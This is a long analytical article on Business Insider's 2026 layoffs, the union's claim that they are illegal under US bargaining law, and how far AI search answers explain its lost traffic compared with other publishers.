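Business Insider has tried to become more specialized before. Peng gave up the general-interest strategy in late 2023, and three rounds of cuts followed before she left. The newsroom changed as she intended. According to Tobitt, original reporting rose from 40% of what the site published in 2024 to 80% in 2026. Over roughly the same two years, American visits more than halved.

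This doesn't prove that the narrower focus failed, since visits might have fallen further without it. Baesler's plan also includes things that Peng's lacked, above all a higher price for professionals and a reason for lead journalists to stay, but he hasn't explained why they should prevent another round of cuts. He has made the plan harder to carry out by shrinking the product and technology team in September, a few months before it has to deliver a new subscription tier.

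The bigger risk is timing. The layoffs save money almost at once, but the premium tier starts in early 2027 with no subscribers of its own, and the old business may keep shrinking in the meantime. Visits that halve in two years fall by about 29% a year. If American visits kept falling at that rate after June 2026, the site would get about nine million fewer a month by June 2027 than a year earlier, or a little over 100 million fewer a year. At three cents a visit, that is a loss of about $3.3 million a year. A premium tier that signed up 16,000 people at $200 in its first few months would only offset that loss, before the cost of serving them.

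## The union's claim that the cuts are illegal

The Insider Union maintains that the layoffs of its members are illegal. At the staff meeting on 2 December, a correspondent told Baesler that "proposed layoffs of union members" during negotiations for a second contract broke the law, and asked whether he would reverse course. Roush quotes the exchange from a recording that Status obtained. Baesler replied that union leaders were already talking with management and indicated that he trusted those talks. The correspondent asked again whether he had known the layoffs were illegal.

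In a written statement the same day, the union and the NewsGuild of New York promised to "fight these illegal layoffs as a union". The passages Lim quotes do not mention a specific law or contract clause.

The claim covers only jobs the union represents. In September, when Baesler cut the product and technology team, more than 20 people outside the union lost their jobs, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *Front page archives* (2026). The company had no duty to bargain with the union over those jobs.

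US law does not forbid layoffs during contract negotiations, but it generally requires the employer to bargain over them first, so the correspondent's claim is too broad if taken literally. In a dispute at NBC, the NewsGuild of New York said more precisely that layoffs during talks on a first contract "must be bargained", Fox News reported.

### The first contract and the talks on a second

Journalists at what was then Insider formed their union in April 2021 and spent two years negotiating a first contract. When the company proposed laying off 60 of them in April 2023, they walked out for a day. Bargaining reduced the number to about 40 and improved the severance pay, Poynter reported.

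The 13-day strike began on 2 June 2023. The Guild had accused the company of unlawfully changing employees' health coverage, and in May the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces collective bargaining law, found merit in the charge. As in the present dispute, the union objected to management making a change on its own while the two sides were still negotiating.

The NewsGuild's *Insider Union wins historic first contract after 13-days of striking* (2023) describes the three-year agreement that ended the strike. The agreement set a minimum salary of $65,000, allowed dismissals only for just cause, and barred layoffs of union members until the end of 2023. The next round of layoffs came 25 days after the ban ended.

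The contract also contains procedures for layoffs. In a statement by the NewsGuild of New York (2025), the union asked management to follow them but didn't describe them. Several of the Guild's other contracts require advance notice of layoffs, and extra severance when a company lays people off out of seniority order, according to Digiday's *How newsroom unions intervene when members get laid off*. Business Insider's contract may be similar.

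The first contract had probably expired by December 2026, unless the two sides extended it, because three years from June 2023 would be about the middle of 2026. The union was already negotiating the second contract on 14 May 2026, when it still asked management, in the NewsGuild of New York's *STATEMENT from Insider Union* (2026), to follow "our existing contract".

In the same statement, the union said it had proposed a new moratorium on layoffs and complained that management had offered nothing in negotiations. A proposal isn't binding until both sides agree to it, so this one doesn't by itself make the December cuts illegal.

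### What an employer may not change during negotiations

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain in good faith with a union that represents their employees. Employers must meet at reasonable times and give the union relevant information when it asks. Business Insider may therefore have to tell the union how many jobs each department lost, even though it can refuse to tell reporters. The law does not require either side to make concessions.

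The duty applies to what lawyers call mandatory subjects, such as pay, hours, working conditions and, normally, layoffs. The NLRB stated in *Port Printing Ad & Specialties* that a decision to lay off employees is a mandatory subject, and that an employer generally has to bargain over it unless a contract already settles the matter.

In NLRB v. Katz (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the law if it changes a mandatory subject of bargaining on its own while negotiating over it. The court called this "a circumvention of the duty to negotiate", because little is left to discuss once management has acted.

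The duty is stricter during contract negotiations. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer must usually reach either an agreement or an "overall impasse" before it makes a change. An overall impasse means that the contract talks as a whole are genuinely deadlocked. If Business Insider and the union could not agree on layoffs but were still making progress on pay and the use of AI, the deadlock over layoffs would not normally be enough to let the company go ahead with them. This is presumably why the correspondent mentioned the second contract.

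If talks fail, the employer may declare an impasse and impose its last offer. The union can dispute the impasse by filing a charge with the NLRB, which then decides whether there was one, according to the board's *Employer union rights and obligations*.

An employer can act sooner in three situations. The first is when the union prevents agreement or impasse. The second is when a recurring event, such as an annual pay review, happens to fall during the talks, provided the union gets notice and a chance to bargain. The third is when an economic emergency compels prompt action. Business Insider's losses may be severe, but Baesler wrote that the leadership team had been building its plan since June, so the company would have to explain why it couldn't have bargained during those months.

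When a union contract expires, most of its terms still bind the employer. The NLRB's *PG Publishing Co., Inc. d/b/a Pittsburgh Post–Gazette* (2022) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that such terms continue as "terms imposed by law" while the parties negotiate. Business Insider's layoff procedures may therefore still apply even if the contract has expired.

If management ignored the old contract's layoff procedures, the union would have a second complaint. If management followed them, it could argue that it changed nothing, because the contract already allowed layoffs on those terms. How strong that argument is depends on the contract's wording and on whether any right to lay people off was meant to outlast it.

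The company could also point to its record of layoffs and argue that another round was past practice. Two NLRB rulings in 2023 made this defence harder, including for employers with expired contracts, according to CalChamber's *Violating an employer's duty to bargain*. They limited changes that involve a lot of management discretion, as choosing which journalists to lay off surely does. But the board's precedents often change when a new administration changes its members. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that an expanded Republican majority has begun reversing earlier rulings, starting with one on employee discipline.

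### Bargaining over a decision or over its effects

The company's best argument may be that it didn't have to bargain over the decision. US law lets owners make some choices about the "scope and direction" of a business without bargaining, a principle usually traced to the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in First National Maintenance. The employer must still bargain over how such a choice affects employees. For example, a publisher may not have to negotiate the closure of its print edition, but it does have to negotiate matters such as severance for the people who printed it.

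Baesler also told the correspondent that he was "reorganizing the whole company", which fits this argument, whether or not he had it in mind. He is splitting the newsroom in two, changing what the company sells and reducing its dependence on traffic. The union could answer that this is an ordinary layoff, because Business Insider will still publish news, essays and videos about business, with fewer people. The NLRB warns that the line between the two "may present a difficult legal question".

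The union's case would be stronger if someone else took over its members' work. Under the board's guidance, a company must bargain over subcontracting that merely substitutes one group of workers for another. In December 2025, the union rallied against a plan to publish 60 AI-generated stories in a month, which managers outside the union would edit, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *Business Insider Rally* (2025). If those managers now do what laid-off editors did, the comparison with subcontracting is fairly close. It is less clear how the rule would apply to work done by the AI tool itself, since a tool is not a group of workers.

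The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* case shows why the difference between a decision and its effects matters. In June 2018 the newspaper told a union of its printing staff that it would print five days a week instead of seven. The two sides met several times and exchanged proposals on the resulting layoffs, but did not agree. In October the newspaper laid off two men while talks on a new contract continued.

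The judge who first heard the case found the layoffs lawful. He treated them as an effect of the move away from print, and concluded that an employer bargaining over effects need not wait for an overall impasse. The board's majority ruled against the newspaper because the expired contract had guaranteed the two men five shifts a week, and did not decide whether the judge was right about impasse. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the board's order in 2023, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the competing arguments than as a precedent for the union.

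If the judge was right and the December cuts resulted from a change in the business, Business Insider could lay off union members without finishing the contract talks. It would still have to bargain over the layoffs themselves, which the *Post-Gazette* did for more than three months.

### Whether the union jobs are already gone

Baesler's first memo was ambiguous about this. He wrote that the people leaving that day already knew, but also that there were still steps to work through with the union. The correspondent, too, corrected "layoffs" to "proposed layoffs" mid-sentence. If the company has only proposed the union job cuts and is willing to change its list, it can say that it is doing what the law requires.

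An offer to talk is not enough if management has already made up its mind. The NLRB's *Albany newspaper settles with Guild following Board decision* describes the closest precedent. In 2009 the *Times Union*, a newspaper in Albany, New York, was negotiating with the local Newspaper Guild after their contract had expired, and the two sides had not agreed on how to choose people for layoffs. Managers put most of the affected employees on paid leave 45 days before the official layoffs, escorted them out of the building, and only then offered to bargain over the selection criteria.

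In 2011 the board ruled that this was unlawful, because by removing people from the building the newspaper had signaled to the Guild that bargaining would be pointless. The newspaper had also ignored the seniority order in the expired contract and graded employees on qualities such as productivity and attitude.

A similar case against Business Insider would depend on what happened around 2 December: whether the union heard about the cuts before its members did, whether those members lost access to their email and the office, and whether management had already given their work to others. It would also depend on whether the talks since then have saved any jobs. Talks in 2023 saved about 20.

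### Remedies, and whether the union has filed a charge

The *Times Union* did not comply with the ruling, so the board went to a federal appeals court, and the parties settled through the court's mediation program. The newspaper paid 11 people more than $800,000 in back pay and interest, an average of about $73,000 each, and compensated them for lost benefits. It offered three of them their jobs back, and the other eight gave up the right to return. The settlement came nearly three years after the layoffs.

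The board's usual remedies are to order an employer to bargain, to offer people their jobs back and to pay them what they would have earned. It can't order Business Insider to keep a newsroom of a certain size forever. An employer that loses can still make the same cuts after bargaining properly.

An NLRB case begins when someone files a charge. No report of a charge over the December cuts appeared in the first days after the announcement, though the union could have filed one without publicizing it. Any charge may take months to resolve. The Guild filed its charge over health coverage in November 2022, and the board took until the following May just to find merit in it.

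The NewsGuild's parent union, the Communications Workers of America, has made a similar accusation against Microsoft. Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating* reports that the union asked the NLRB to intervene after the company included more than 400 unionized video game employees in mass layoffs, allegedly without negotiating.

### Consultation in Britain

The British cuts are still proposals. As the law stood in 2025, an employer that proposed at least 20 redundancies at one workplace within 90 days had to consult a recognized union or elected representatives about ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number and soften their consequences. The first dismissal could take effect no sooner than 30 days after consultation began, or 45 days if the employer proposed 100 or more. For smaller cuts, employers were expected to consult employees individually.

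Business Insider hasn't said how many people work in its British office. Cutting a quarter of them would affect 20 or more people only if the office had at least 80.

### New York's notice law

New York, where Business Insider has its headquarters, also requires advance notice of large layoffs, whether or not the employees have a union. Under the state's WARN Act as it stood in 2025, employers with at least 50 full-time workers in New York had to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. A layoff counted as a mass layoff if it affected at least 25 full-time workers who made up at least 33% of the staff at one site, or at least 250 workers regardless of their share of the staff.

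A 25% cut spread evenly across the company would fall short of the law's 33% threshold. Total job losses, probably between 95 and 155, are also well below 250. But the law counts people at each site, and departments outside the newsroom lost more than a quarter of their jobs. If 200 people worked at the New York office, the company would have to lay off 66 of them to reach 33%, compared with 50 in an even cut. Without figures for the office, one can't rule out that the cuts there reached the threshold.

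Since March 2025, the state's notice form has included a question about whether automation contributed to the layoffs. The question seems to be about technology that does employees' work, so a publisher that lost its readers to Google's AI answers could probably answer no, even though AI had contributed to the job losses.

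## What other publishers did about the same loss of visits

In 2026, the publishers that lost the largest share of their search visits did not cut the largest share of their staff. Google changed its results pages for every publisher at once, so comparing publishers offers a rough test of how directly lost visits lead to lost jobs, and the comparison suggests that the link is not simple.

### The Washington Post

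On 4 February 2026 the *Washington Post* told employees it was cutting a third of its staff. *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that more than 300 of about 800 journalists were losing their jobs. The *Post* closed its sports and books departments, suspended its daily podcast and shut several foreign bureaus.

Executive editor Matt Murray gave his reasons in a memo that Tobitt published in full. He wrote that search was in serious decline and that the *Post*'s visits from unpaid search results had "fallen by nearly half in the last three years", but he didn't give search's share of all visits. In the next sentence, he wrote that AI was still in its "early days" but was already changing what readers expect. Like Baesler ten months later, he mentioned both search and AI without writing that one had caused the other.

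Murray's figure covers three years starting in early 2023, more than a year before Google launched AI Overviews, so some of the fall may come from Google's ranking changes. Murray also faulted the paper itself, saying that its video had not kept up, that it published far fewer stories a day than five years earlier, and that it wrote too often "for one slice of the audience". EMARKETER's *The Washington Post lays off 30% as AI erodes search traffic* mentions only AI and search in its title, but the article also lists sustained losses and falling subscriptions.

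*Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that the Post's publisher, Will Lewis, told staff in June 2024 that the paper had lost $177 million over two years. AI Overviews had been open to the American public for only a few weeks by then, so they can have contributed almost nothing to that loss. The paper continued to lose tens of millions of dollars afterwards.

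The *Post* had more than three million paying subscribers at its peak and about two million by February 2026. At least 250,000 are believed to have cancelled after the paper decided in October 2024 not to endorse a presidential candidate, a decision for which its owner, Jeff Bezos, took responsibility. If each of them paid $100 a year, a price made up for illustration, the paper would have lost $25 million a year. At the three cents a visit used earlier for Business Insider, that equals the revenue from more than 800 million visits a year.

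Marty Baron, who edited the paper during its growth, accepted that it had "acute business problems" but said decisions "from the very top" had made them infinitely worse. Employees made a similar case in CJR's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026). Lewis tried to launch a premium subscription for local news, with events and a newsletter, but it never worked. One departing employee called much of it "the right idea, but poor execution". The cuts also seemed to contradict the strategy. Murray named health as a priority, yet the paper dismissed nine of its 14 health reporters. It also let go the writer of a newsletter with nearly 500,000 subscribers.

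The deficits and the cancellations support the critics, although the critics have reasons to blame the current leadership, since they lost their jobs or, in Baron's case, ran the newsroom in better years. They have a weaker case that better management could have avoided layoffs altogether, because the newsroom had grown by about 85% at its peak under Bezos and interest in political coverage later fell. According to CJR, the newsroom had already lost about 400 people in the four years before the February cuts.

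The timing also depended on the owner. Jeff Bezos, whose fortune Bloomberg estimates at $261 billion, could have kept covering the Washington Post's losses, but a spokesperson told CJR that the paper aims to break even by the end of 2026.

### People Inc.

People Inc. lost more of its visits from Google than the *Post* did, and faster. It owns *People*, Allrecipes, Investopedia and dozens of other titles, and many of its pages offer recipes, definitions and advice, which AI answers replace easily. Google search supplied 55% of visits to its main sites in early 2024, 34% a year later and 25% in early 2026, according to Press Gazette. By September 2026 the share was about 20%. The number of visits from Google also fell, by 70% in two years, according to 久遠 (2026) in *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に*, an article for a Japanese trade site.

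Visits to People Inc.'s main sites from all sources, including Google, fell 26% from a year earlier to 1.61 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). The company mainly blamed AI search and reported in its presentation that AI Overviews had 82% "penetration". If that means the share of relevant searches that show an AI Overview, it is about twice the share Agarwal and Sen found among their participants.

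Yet digital revenue rose 2%, or $5 million, to $288.5 million, its 12th quarter of growth in a row. The growth came from licensing, which rose 49% from a year earlier, or about $17 million, to $52.7 million. All other digital revenue fell by about $12 million, or 5%. Digital advertising fell 8%, much less than visits did, partly because some of it runs outside the company's websites.

The growth is also slowing. Digital revenue rose 14% in the last quarter of 2025, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?*. Press Gazette and VideoWeek (2026) reported increases of 8% and 6% for the next two quarters, before growth fell to 2% in the third quarter of 2026. Income that doesn't depend on visits made up 43% of digital revenue, up from 41% at the start of the year. Print revenue fell 16%, so the publishing business as a whole shrank by 5%.

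People Inc. also laid off 195 people, about 6% of its workforce, on 29 October (Sunil, 2026, *People Inc. lays off 195 employees*). Chief executive Neil Vogel wrote that the vast majority of those laid off worked in print and "legacy web businesses", and that the company had hired 320 people during the year. He had told investors in September that "the Google risk is out of the business", but the layoffs in the web business suggest that some of that risk remained for employees.

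### Ziff Davis, USA TODAY Co. and the New York Times

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, is closer to the old Business Insider, with a lot of technology news and shopping advice. Rijo (2026) reports in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* that the company's visits from Google's unpaid results fell about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling about 23% a year earlier. Together, the two declines cut these visits by roughly half. Revenue fell 5.6%, and the company expects to have 10% fewer employees by the end of the year. Lost visits may explain only part of that reduction, because AI now writes more than 90% of the company's proposed code changes and may be replacing some of the work.

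Total revenue at USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, fell 7.4% in the same quarter, but revenue from the advertising that depends most on search visitors fell 32%. The company blamed fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner and a new Google policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button. Its monthly audience fell by only 14%, from 187 million people to 161 million. It has since described a programme to cut annual costs by $100 million.

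The *New York Times* is often cited as the counterexample because it earns so much from subscriptions. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* lists it among the large publishers whose revenue was still growing in late 2026, though they expected growth to slow as traffic fell. Without a figure for its search visits, one can't tell whether the *Times* grew despite a similar loss or lost fewer visits.

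| Publisher | Change in visits | Revenue | Job cuts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Search visits down nearly half in three years | Not disclosed | A third of staff |
| Business Insider | All US visits down more than half in two years | Not given in Baesler's memos | About 25% in December, after two smaller rounds |
| Ziff Davis | Google visits down about half in two years | Down 5.6% | 10% by the end of the year |
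| People Inc. | Google visits down 70% in two years | Digital up 2%, publishing as a whole down 5% | About 6% in October |

### Payment under licences

Under a paid licence, an AI company may use an article to train a model, to adjust a finished model (fine-tuning), or to look up facts while answering a question (grounding). Grounding matters most for lost visits because readers see the resulting answer instead of the article.

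Axel Springer had an agreement with OpenAI by early 2024, when Peng cited it as a precedent for being paid. It didn't prevent the cuts of 2025 and 2026. Business Insider's share of the money would have to be about $11 million a year to make up for the American visits it has lost since 2024, at the invented rate of three cents a visit. The agreement brings in nothing from Google, where most of the lost visits came from.

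People Inc. is the best evidence that licensing can replace a meaningful amount of lost revenue. It has a deal with Microsoft, described in Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, and licensing now supplies 18% of its digital revenue. AI companies pay only part of that 18%, which also includes revenue from Apple News and other partners that distribute its articles.

Some partnerships fund new work instead. Axios and OpenAI planned nine more local newsletters in early 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* (2026). Ziff Davis is open to licensing but is waiting for the outcome of its copyright suit against OpenAI. A publisher that signs a licensing deal before a court rules may accept too little money, or may be paid when the court would have found it was owed nothing.

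### Lawsuits against Google

Google has had less need to buy licences for its AI answers because publishers already let it read their pages so that those pages appear in search results. Penske Media, which owns *Variety*, *Rolling Stone* and *The Hollywood Reporter*, argued that Google broke antitrust law by using those pages for AI summaries. The education company Chegg brought a similar case.

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both lawsuits on 30 September 2026. Penske and Chegg had described only an "expectation" that Google would send them visits in return for free content, Mehta wrote, and "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Publishers built companies on this expectation, which is much the same as the one Peng had in mind when she called Google a helpful librarian.

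According to the title of Montti (2026), *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, the judge accepted that publishers had been harmed. The claims failed for lack of an agreement, so evidence of lost clicks, such as Agarwal and Sen's experiment, wouldn't have saved them. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, describes the ruling as publishers' second major defeat of the year over AI Overviews. The antitrust ruling doesn't settle whether copyright law allows AI companies to copy articles.

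### Rules that let a site refuse

A publisher has always been able to block Google completely, but doing so also removes the publisher from Google's search results. Vogel told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that blocking Google was "100% on the table". A few weeks later he said that People Inc. was "clearly not turning this off now" (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). Google still supplied about a fifth of the company's visits, too many to give up to strengthen its bargaining position.

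On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let sites withhold their content from AI answers while staying in ordinary search. The CMA's full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), forbids Google to lower a site's ranking for withholding content. Google must also link clearly to its sources and show publishers how people interact with their content in AI answers.

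Most of the order was due to take effect after six months, at the beginning of December, within days of Business Insider's announcement. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold single pages from AI answers. A company like Business Insider could then withhold an exclusive but leave a routine story in. The order covers publishers in any country, but only where Google shows its answers to people in Britain.

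Google began testing its own setting the same month. By July some, but not all, sites in the United States and other countries also had it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). PPC Land reports that the setting applies to a whole site and that sites are included by default. The CMA's order doesn't cover answers shown outside Britain, so publishers that use the setting to stay out of those answers depend on Google to keep offering it.

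Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further. The BBC, the *Guardian*'s owner and DMG Media argued that Google should use separate programs, called crawlers, to collect web pages for search and for AI. A publisher could then block the AI crawler itself instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. Google objected that this would be costly and no better for consumers, and the CMA chose the setting.

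The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA hopes that publishers who can refuse will be able to negotiate payment, and it plans to watch for such deals as a sign that the order works. This seems optimistic for most news, because Google loses little when one site refuses if others cover the same subject. Publishers with exclusive reporting are in a stronger position.

The European Commission is further behind. It is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI is anticompetitive, and in June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was still waiting for developments in that case.

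### Why some publishers cut more than others

Of the publishers in the table, People Inc. lost the largest share of its Google visits but made the smallest cut. The *Post* made the largest cut, though its loss of visits was smaller and slower. Changes in their other income explain the difference better. People Inc.'s licensing income grew as its visits fell, while the *Post* was already running a large deficit and lost subscribers along with search visits.

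The *Post* had about two million subscribers and still cut a third of its staff, because subscriptions protect a publisher only while people keep paying. Baesler's plan for a premium tier also depends on people continuing to pay. Owners' patience matters too, though traffic figures don't measure it.

This comparison covers only a handful of companies, and one more case could change the pattern. The companies also measure different things over different periods. People Inc. counts visits to 19 sites, Ziff Davis counts referrals from Google, and the *Post* gave one rounded figure for three years. The 6% at People Inc. leaves out job losses from a restructuring it announced in April. All of these companies were exposed to Google's AI answers, so the comparison can't show what would have happened to a publisher without them.

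Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect. Tobitt (2026), in *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*, counts about 6,000 journalism jobs cut in Britain and the United States in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. The highest total was in 2023, the year before Google launched AI Overviews.

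## How much of Business Insider's decline AI answers explain

Visits are a better measure of AI's effect than layoffs, because a company can delay layoffs or make them for other reasons. Business Insider's visits fell by about two-thirds between January 2021 and September 2025. AI answers probably caused a small share of that loss and a larger share of the loss since 2024.

Business Insider doesn't publish its traffic, and it has not released the search figures that Baesler gave staff in September 2026. The best public numbers are Similarweb's estimates. According to Press Gazette's *Top 50 US news websites* (2026), Similarweb gets its data from websites and apps that share their own visitor counts, from networks that collect it from people's devices, from partner companies and from public web pages. It then uses machine learning to estimate total visits.

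The oldest figure below comes from *Business Insider's pivot away from SEO* (Roush, 2025), which relays an article by Christiana Sciaudone of the newsletter A Media Operator. The two September figures come from *Business Insider's Paywall Backslide* (Darcy, 2025), and the others come from Press Gazette.

| Month | Visits worldwide | Visits from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 188.5 million | – |
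| January 2024 | – | 74.4 million |
| September 2024 | 104 million | – |
| October 2024 | 93.6 million | 64.3 million |
| September 2025 | 64.4 million | – |
| June 2026 | – | 30.9 million |

The early figures are the least certain. The company still had two websites at the beginning of 2024, as Peng reminded staff in a memo that Roush published. If the 2021 figure covers only one of them, the company has lost more visits than the table shows. Similarweb also changed its model in mid-2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews, so part of the difference between January and October 2024 may come from the new model.

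### When the visits disappeared

AI Overviews can't have taken visits that the site lost before Google launched them in May 2024. Other causes continued after the launch, so dividing the later loss by the whole loss gives a rough ceiling on their share:

largest possible share = fall after launch ÷ total fall

The worldwide figure closest to the launch is for September 2024. Monthly visits fell by 124.1 million between January 2021 and September 2025, and 39.6 million of that drop came after September 2024. AI answers could therefore explain at most 32% of the decline, or slightly more if visits were also falling in the summer of 2024. That maximum has probably risen since September 2025. Americans made 69% of the visits in October 2024. If they still did in June 2026, the site had about 45 million visits worldwide that month, and AI answers could explain up to 41% of the decline since January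 2021.

The result is similar for search traffic alone. Similarweb estimates that it fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. If the site lost the same number of search visits every month, about 31% of the loss came after the launch, because 11 of those 36 months did.

But the result depends heavily on the starting month. January 2021 was the site's best month between 2020 and 2025, with a pandemic, an attack on the US Capitol and a new president in the news, so any count that starts there puts most of the loss before 2024. From January 2024 to June 2026, American visits fell by 43.5 million, and 33.4 million of that, or 77%, came after October 2024. The later start is more relevant to the 2026 cuts because by the end of January 2024 the company had already cut staff twice in response to earlier troubles.

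The decline sped up. Visits fell 45% in the 44 months to September 2024, or about 15% a year, and then 38% in the following year. At the old rate, the site would have had about 88 million visits in September 2025, 24 million more than it got. The earlier trend therefore doesn't explain around 60% of that year's loss. AI Overviews are an obvious possible cause, but during the same year Business Insider also tightened its paywall and closed most of its commerce business, and a presidential election that had drawn people to the news ended.

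This calculation leaves out chatbots. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022 and could have taken some of the earlier visits, so AI answers as a whole could explain somewhat more of the decline than AI Overviews alone could. The difference is probably small for a news site, since the first versions of ChatGPT couldn't look up recent events.

### Search compared with other visits

AI Overviews can prevent clicks only on search results pages. If they were the main cause of the decline, visits from search should have fallen much more than visits from other sources.

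Business Insider's search traffic fell by about 23% a year between April 2022 and April 2025. Its total visits, including those from search, fell almost as fast, by about 21% a year between January 2021 and September 2025. The comparison is crude because the periods differ and there are no public figures for its social or direct visits (those in which people type the address or use a bookmark).

Better figures are available for the industry. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) used Similarweb data to track the 50 biggest US news sites. Between July 2024 and July 2026, their visits fell 37% and their search traffic fell 42%. Search supplied about 32% of visits at the start, so visits from everywhere else must have fallen by about 35%. If search traffic had also fallen by 35%, the sites would have had about 12% more search visits in July 2026, equal to only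 about 6% of all the visits they lost.

I would not take the 6% as a measure of AI's effect, though.

The small gap probably understates the effect of AI answers, because people who find a site through Google may later return to it directly, so losing search visits eventually reduces direct visits too. People who ask a chatbot about the news may also stop opening news sites. And July 2024 was the group's peak, during a dramatic election campaign that had raised visits of every kind. Still, the small gap makes it hard to argue that AI Overviews alone caused most of the industry's lost visits.

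Business Insider's search traffic may have fallen much further than its other traffic by September 2026. Korach, who reported Baesler's internal figures from a recording, called the search loss "stunning". A steeper fall in search traffic would fit the spread of AI Overviews and the launch of AI Mode after April 2025, but lower search rankings could have had the same effect.

### Advice, shopping and news

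AI answers seem to take more visits from advice and explanatory articles than from news. Business Insider has not published visits by subject, so one has to infer from its decisions which articles lost the most visits.

The company evidently considered shopping advice the most exposed. In May 2025 Peng closed most of the commerce business because it relied on search. But according to PPC Land, a Google algorithm change had already cut visits to the shopping sections of several large publishers, so Business Insider's shopping pages may have lost visits even without AI answers. The other subjects Peng cut had once done well on "other platforms". That probably means Facebook more than Google, so AI answers are an unlikely cause of their decline.

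If AI answers mainly replace advice and rewritten news, a site that gives those up should lose fewer visits afterwards. Peng said in March 2026 that this had happened, and credited original reporting for the growth in visits in January and February. Her figures for the shift to original reporting are a little unreliable. *Business Insider execs hoping for a reset* (Roush, 2026) reports that in mid-January she told staff that more than half of the site's stories included exclusive or original reporting. Seven weeks later she put the share at more than 80%. A newsroom can hardly change that much in seven weeks, so the two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions.

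The growth didn't last. Visits from Americans fell about 30% in nine months, from about 44 million in September 2025, assuming Americans made 69% of that month's visits, to 30.9 million in June 2026. This fall came after the site had given up much of the material that AI answers replace most easily, so either AI answers had begun to take visits from original reporting too, or something else was keeping readers away.

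Original reporting is still vulnerable to AI answers because other outlets rewrite it. In the March memo, which Roush published, Peng reported that other outlets were picking up Business Insider's stories 47% more often than a year earlier. This is good for its reputation, but every rewrite gives Google another page from which to summarize the story.

### Fewer staff, fewer subjects and a paywall

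A smaller newsroom usually publishes less, so the layoffs themselves could have reduced visits. There are no public counts of the site's articles, but two of Peng's claims allow a guess at how the total changed: the newsroom had doubled its original reporting by May 2025, and original reporting rose from 40% of everything it published in 2024 to 80% in 2026. If original reporting stayed at twice its old level, the total number of articles hardly changed. If the layoffs cut original reporting to one and a half times its old level, the site published a quarter fewer articles.

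Even then, the site would probably have lost much less than a quarter of its visits, because the company said it was dropping subjects that few people still read. But it also closed most of its commerce section, giving up the search visits those pages still got.

The decline also began too early for the 2025 layoffs to explain all of it. In October 2024, seven months before the company cut 21% of its staff, its worldwide visits fell 10.3% in a month. Press Gazette reported that only ten of the world's 50 biggest English-language news sites lost visits that month, and that Business Insider had the largest percentage drop. AI Overviews don't easily explain that drop, because the other sites appeared in the same search results.

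The paywall that Darcy blamed is a more likely cause. After the company removed most of it in November 2025, visits in January and February were higher than a year earlier, by Peng's count, even though Google was still showing AI Overviews. American visits were very low in June 2026, and the site had a paywall again by August, when Tobitt described it. It isn't clear exactly when the paywall returned, but visits seem to have risen after most of it was removed and fallen around the time it came back.

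Removing the paywall may have contributed little to the growth in early 2026. If most of the 38% fall happened in the last months of 2024, visits were already low by January 2025, and the site could beat that level a year later just by holding steady. Peng did say traffic had been steady since August.

Evidence from other sites is mixed too. Search Engine Land's *News site traffic is shrinking* reports that US visits to the BBC's site fell 15% in July 2025, when the BBC was testing a US paywall. But the Reuters and Associated Press sites lost more that month. In the same article, Barry Adams, a search consultant for publishers, calls AI the "obvious scapegoat" and also blames paywalls, changing habits and a saturated market.

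### A rough estimate

The experiment on AI Overviews is another way to estimate how much of the decline they explain. In it, they reduced clicks by about 19% across all searches, and by about 40% on the searches that showed them.

If Business Insider got 32% of its visits from search, the average for big American news sites in 2024, a 19% loss of those visits would reduce its total visits by about 6%. At the other extreme, if it got half of its visits from search and Google showed an AI Overview every time, a 40% loss of search visits would reduce the total by 20%. Its American visits fell by a little over 50% in the two years to June 2026, so AI Overviews would account for roughly an eighth to two-fifths of the loss.

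The middle of that range, about a quarter of the loss, seems a reasonable guess. That is nearly eight million American visits a month. Business Insider relied on search more than many news sites did, and much of what it published about careers and money is easy to summarize, but Google doesn't show an AI Overview for every search. AI Mode, chatbots and the loss of readers who would have come back would all raise the figure.

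The 50 biggest sites lost 37% of their visits over almost the same two years, so most of Business Insider's loss could come from causes it shared with them, including AI answers, lower interest in news after the election and changing habits. The rest came from something particular to Business Insider, which could be the paywall and the abandoned subjects, or a mix of articles that was unusually easy for AI answers to replace. Tobitt's comparison may slightly understate the industry's decline, because it leaves out sites that lost enough visits to drop out of the top 50.

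### Revenue, subscribers and strategy

Lost visits lead to layoffs by reducing revenue. People familiar with the company told Sciaudone that it was not profitable and expected revenue of about $120 million in 2025, 25% less than in 2024. That implies revenue of about $160 million in 2024.

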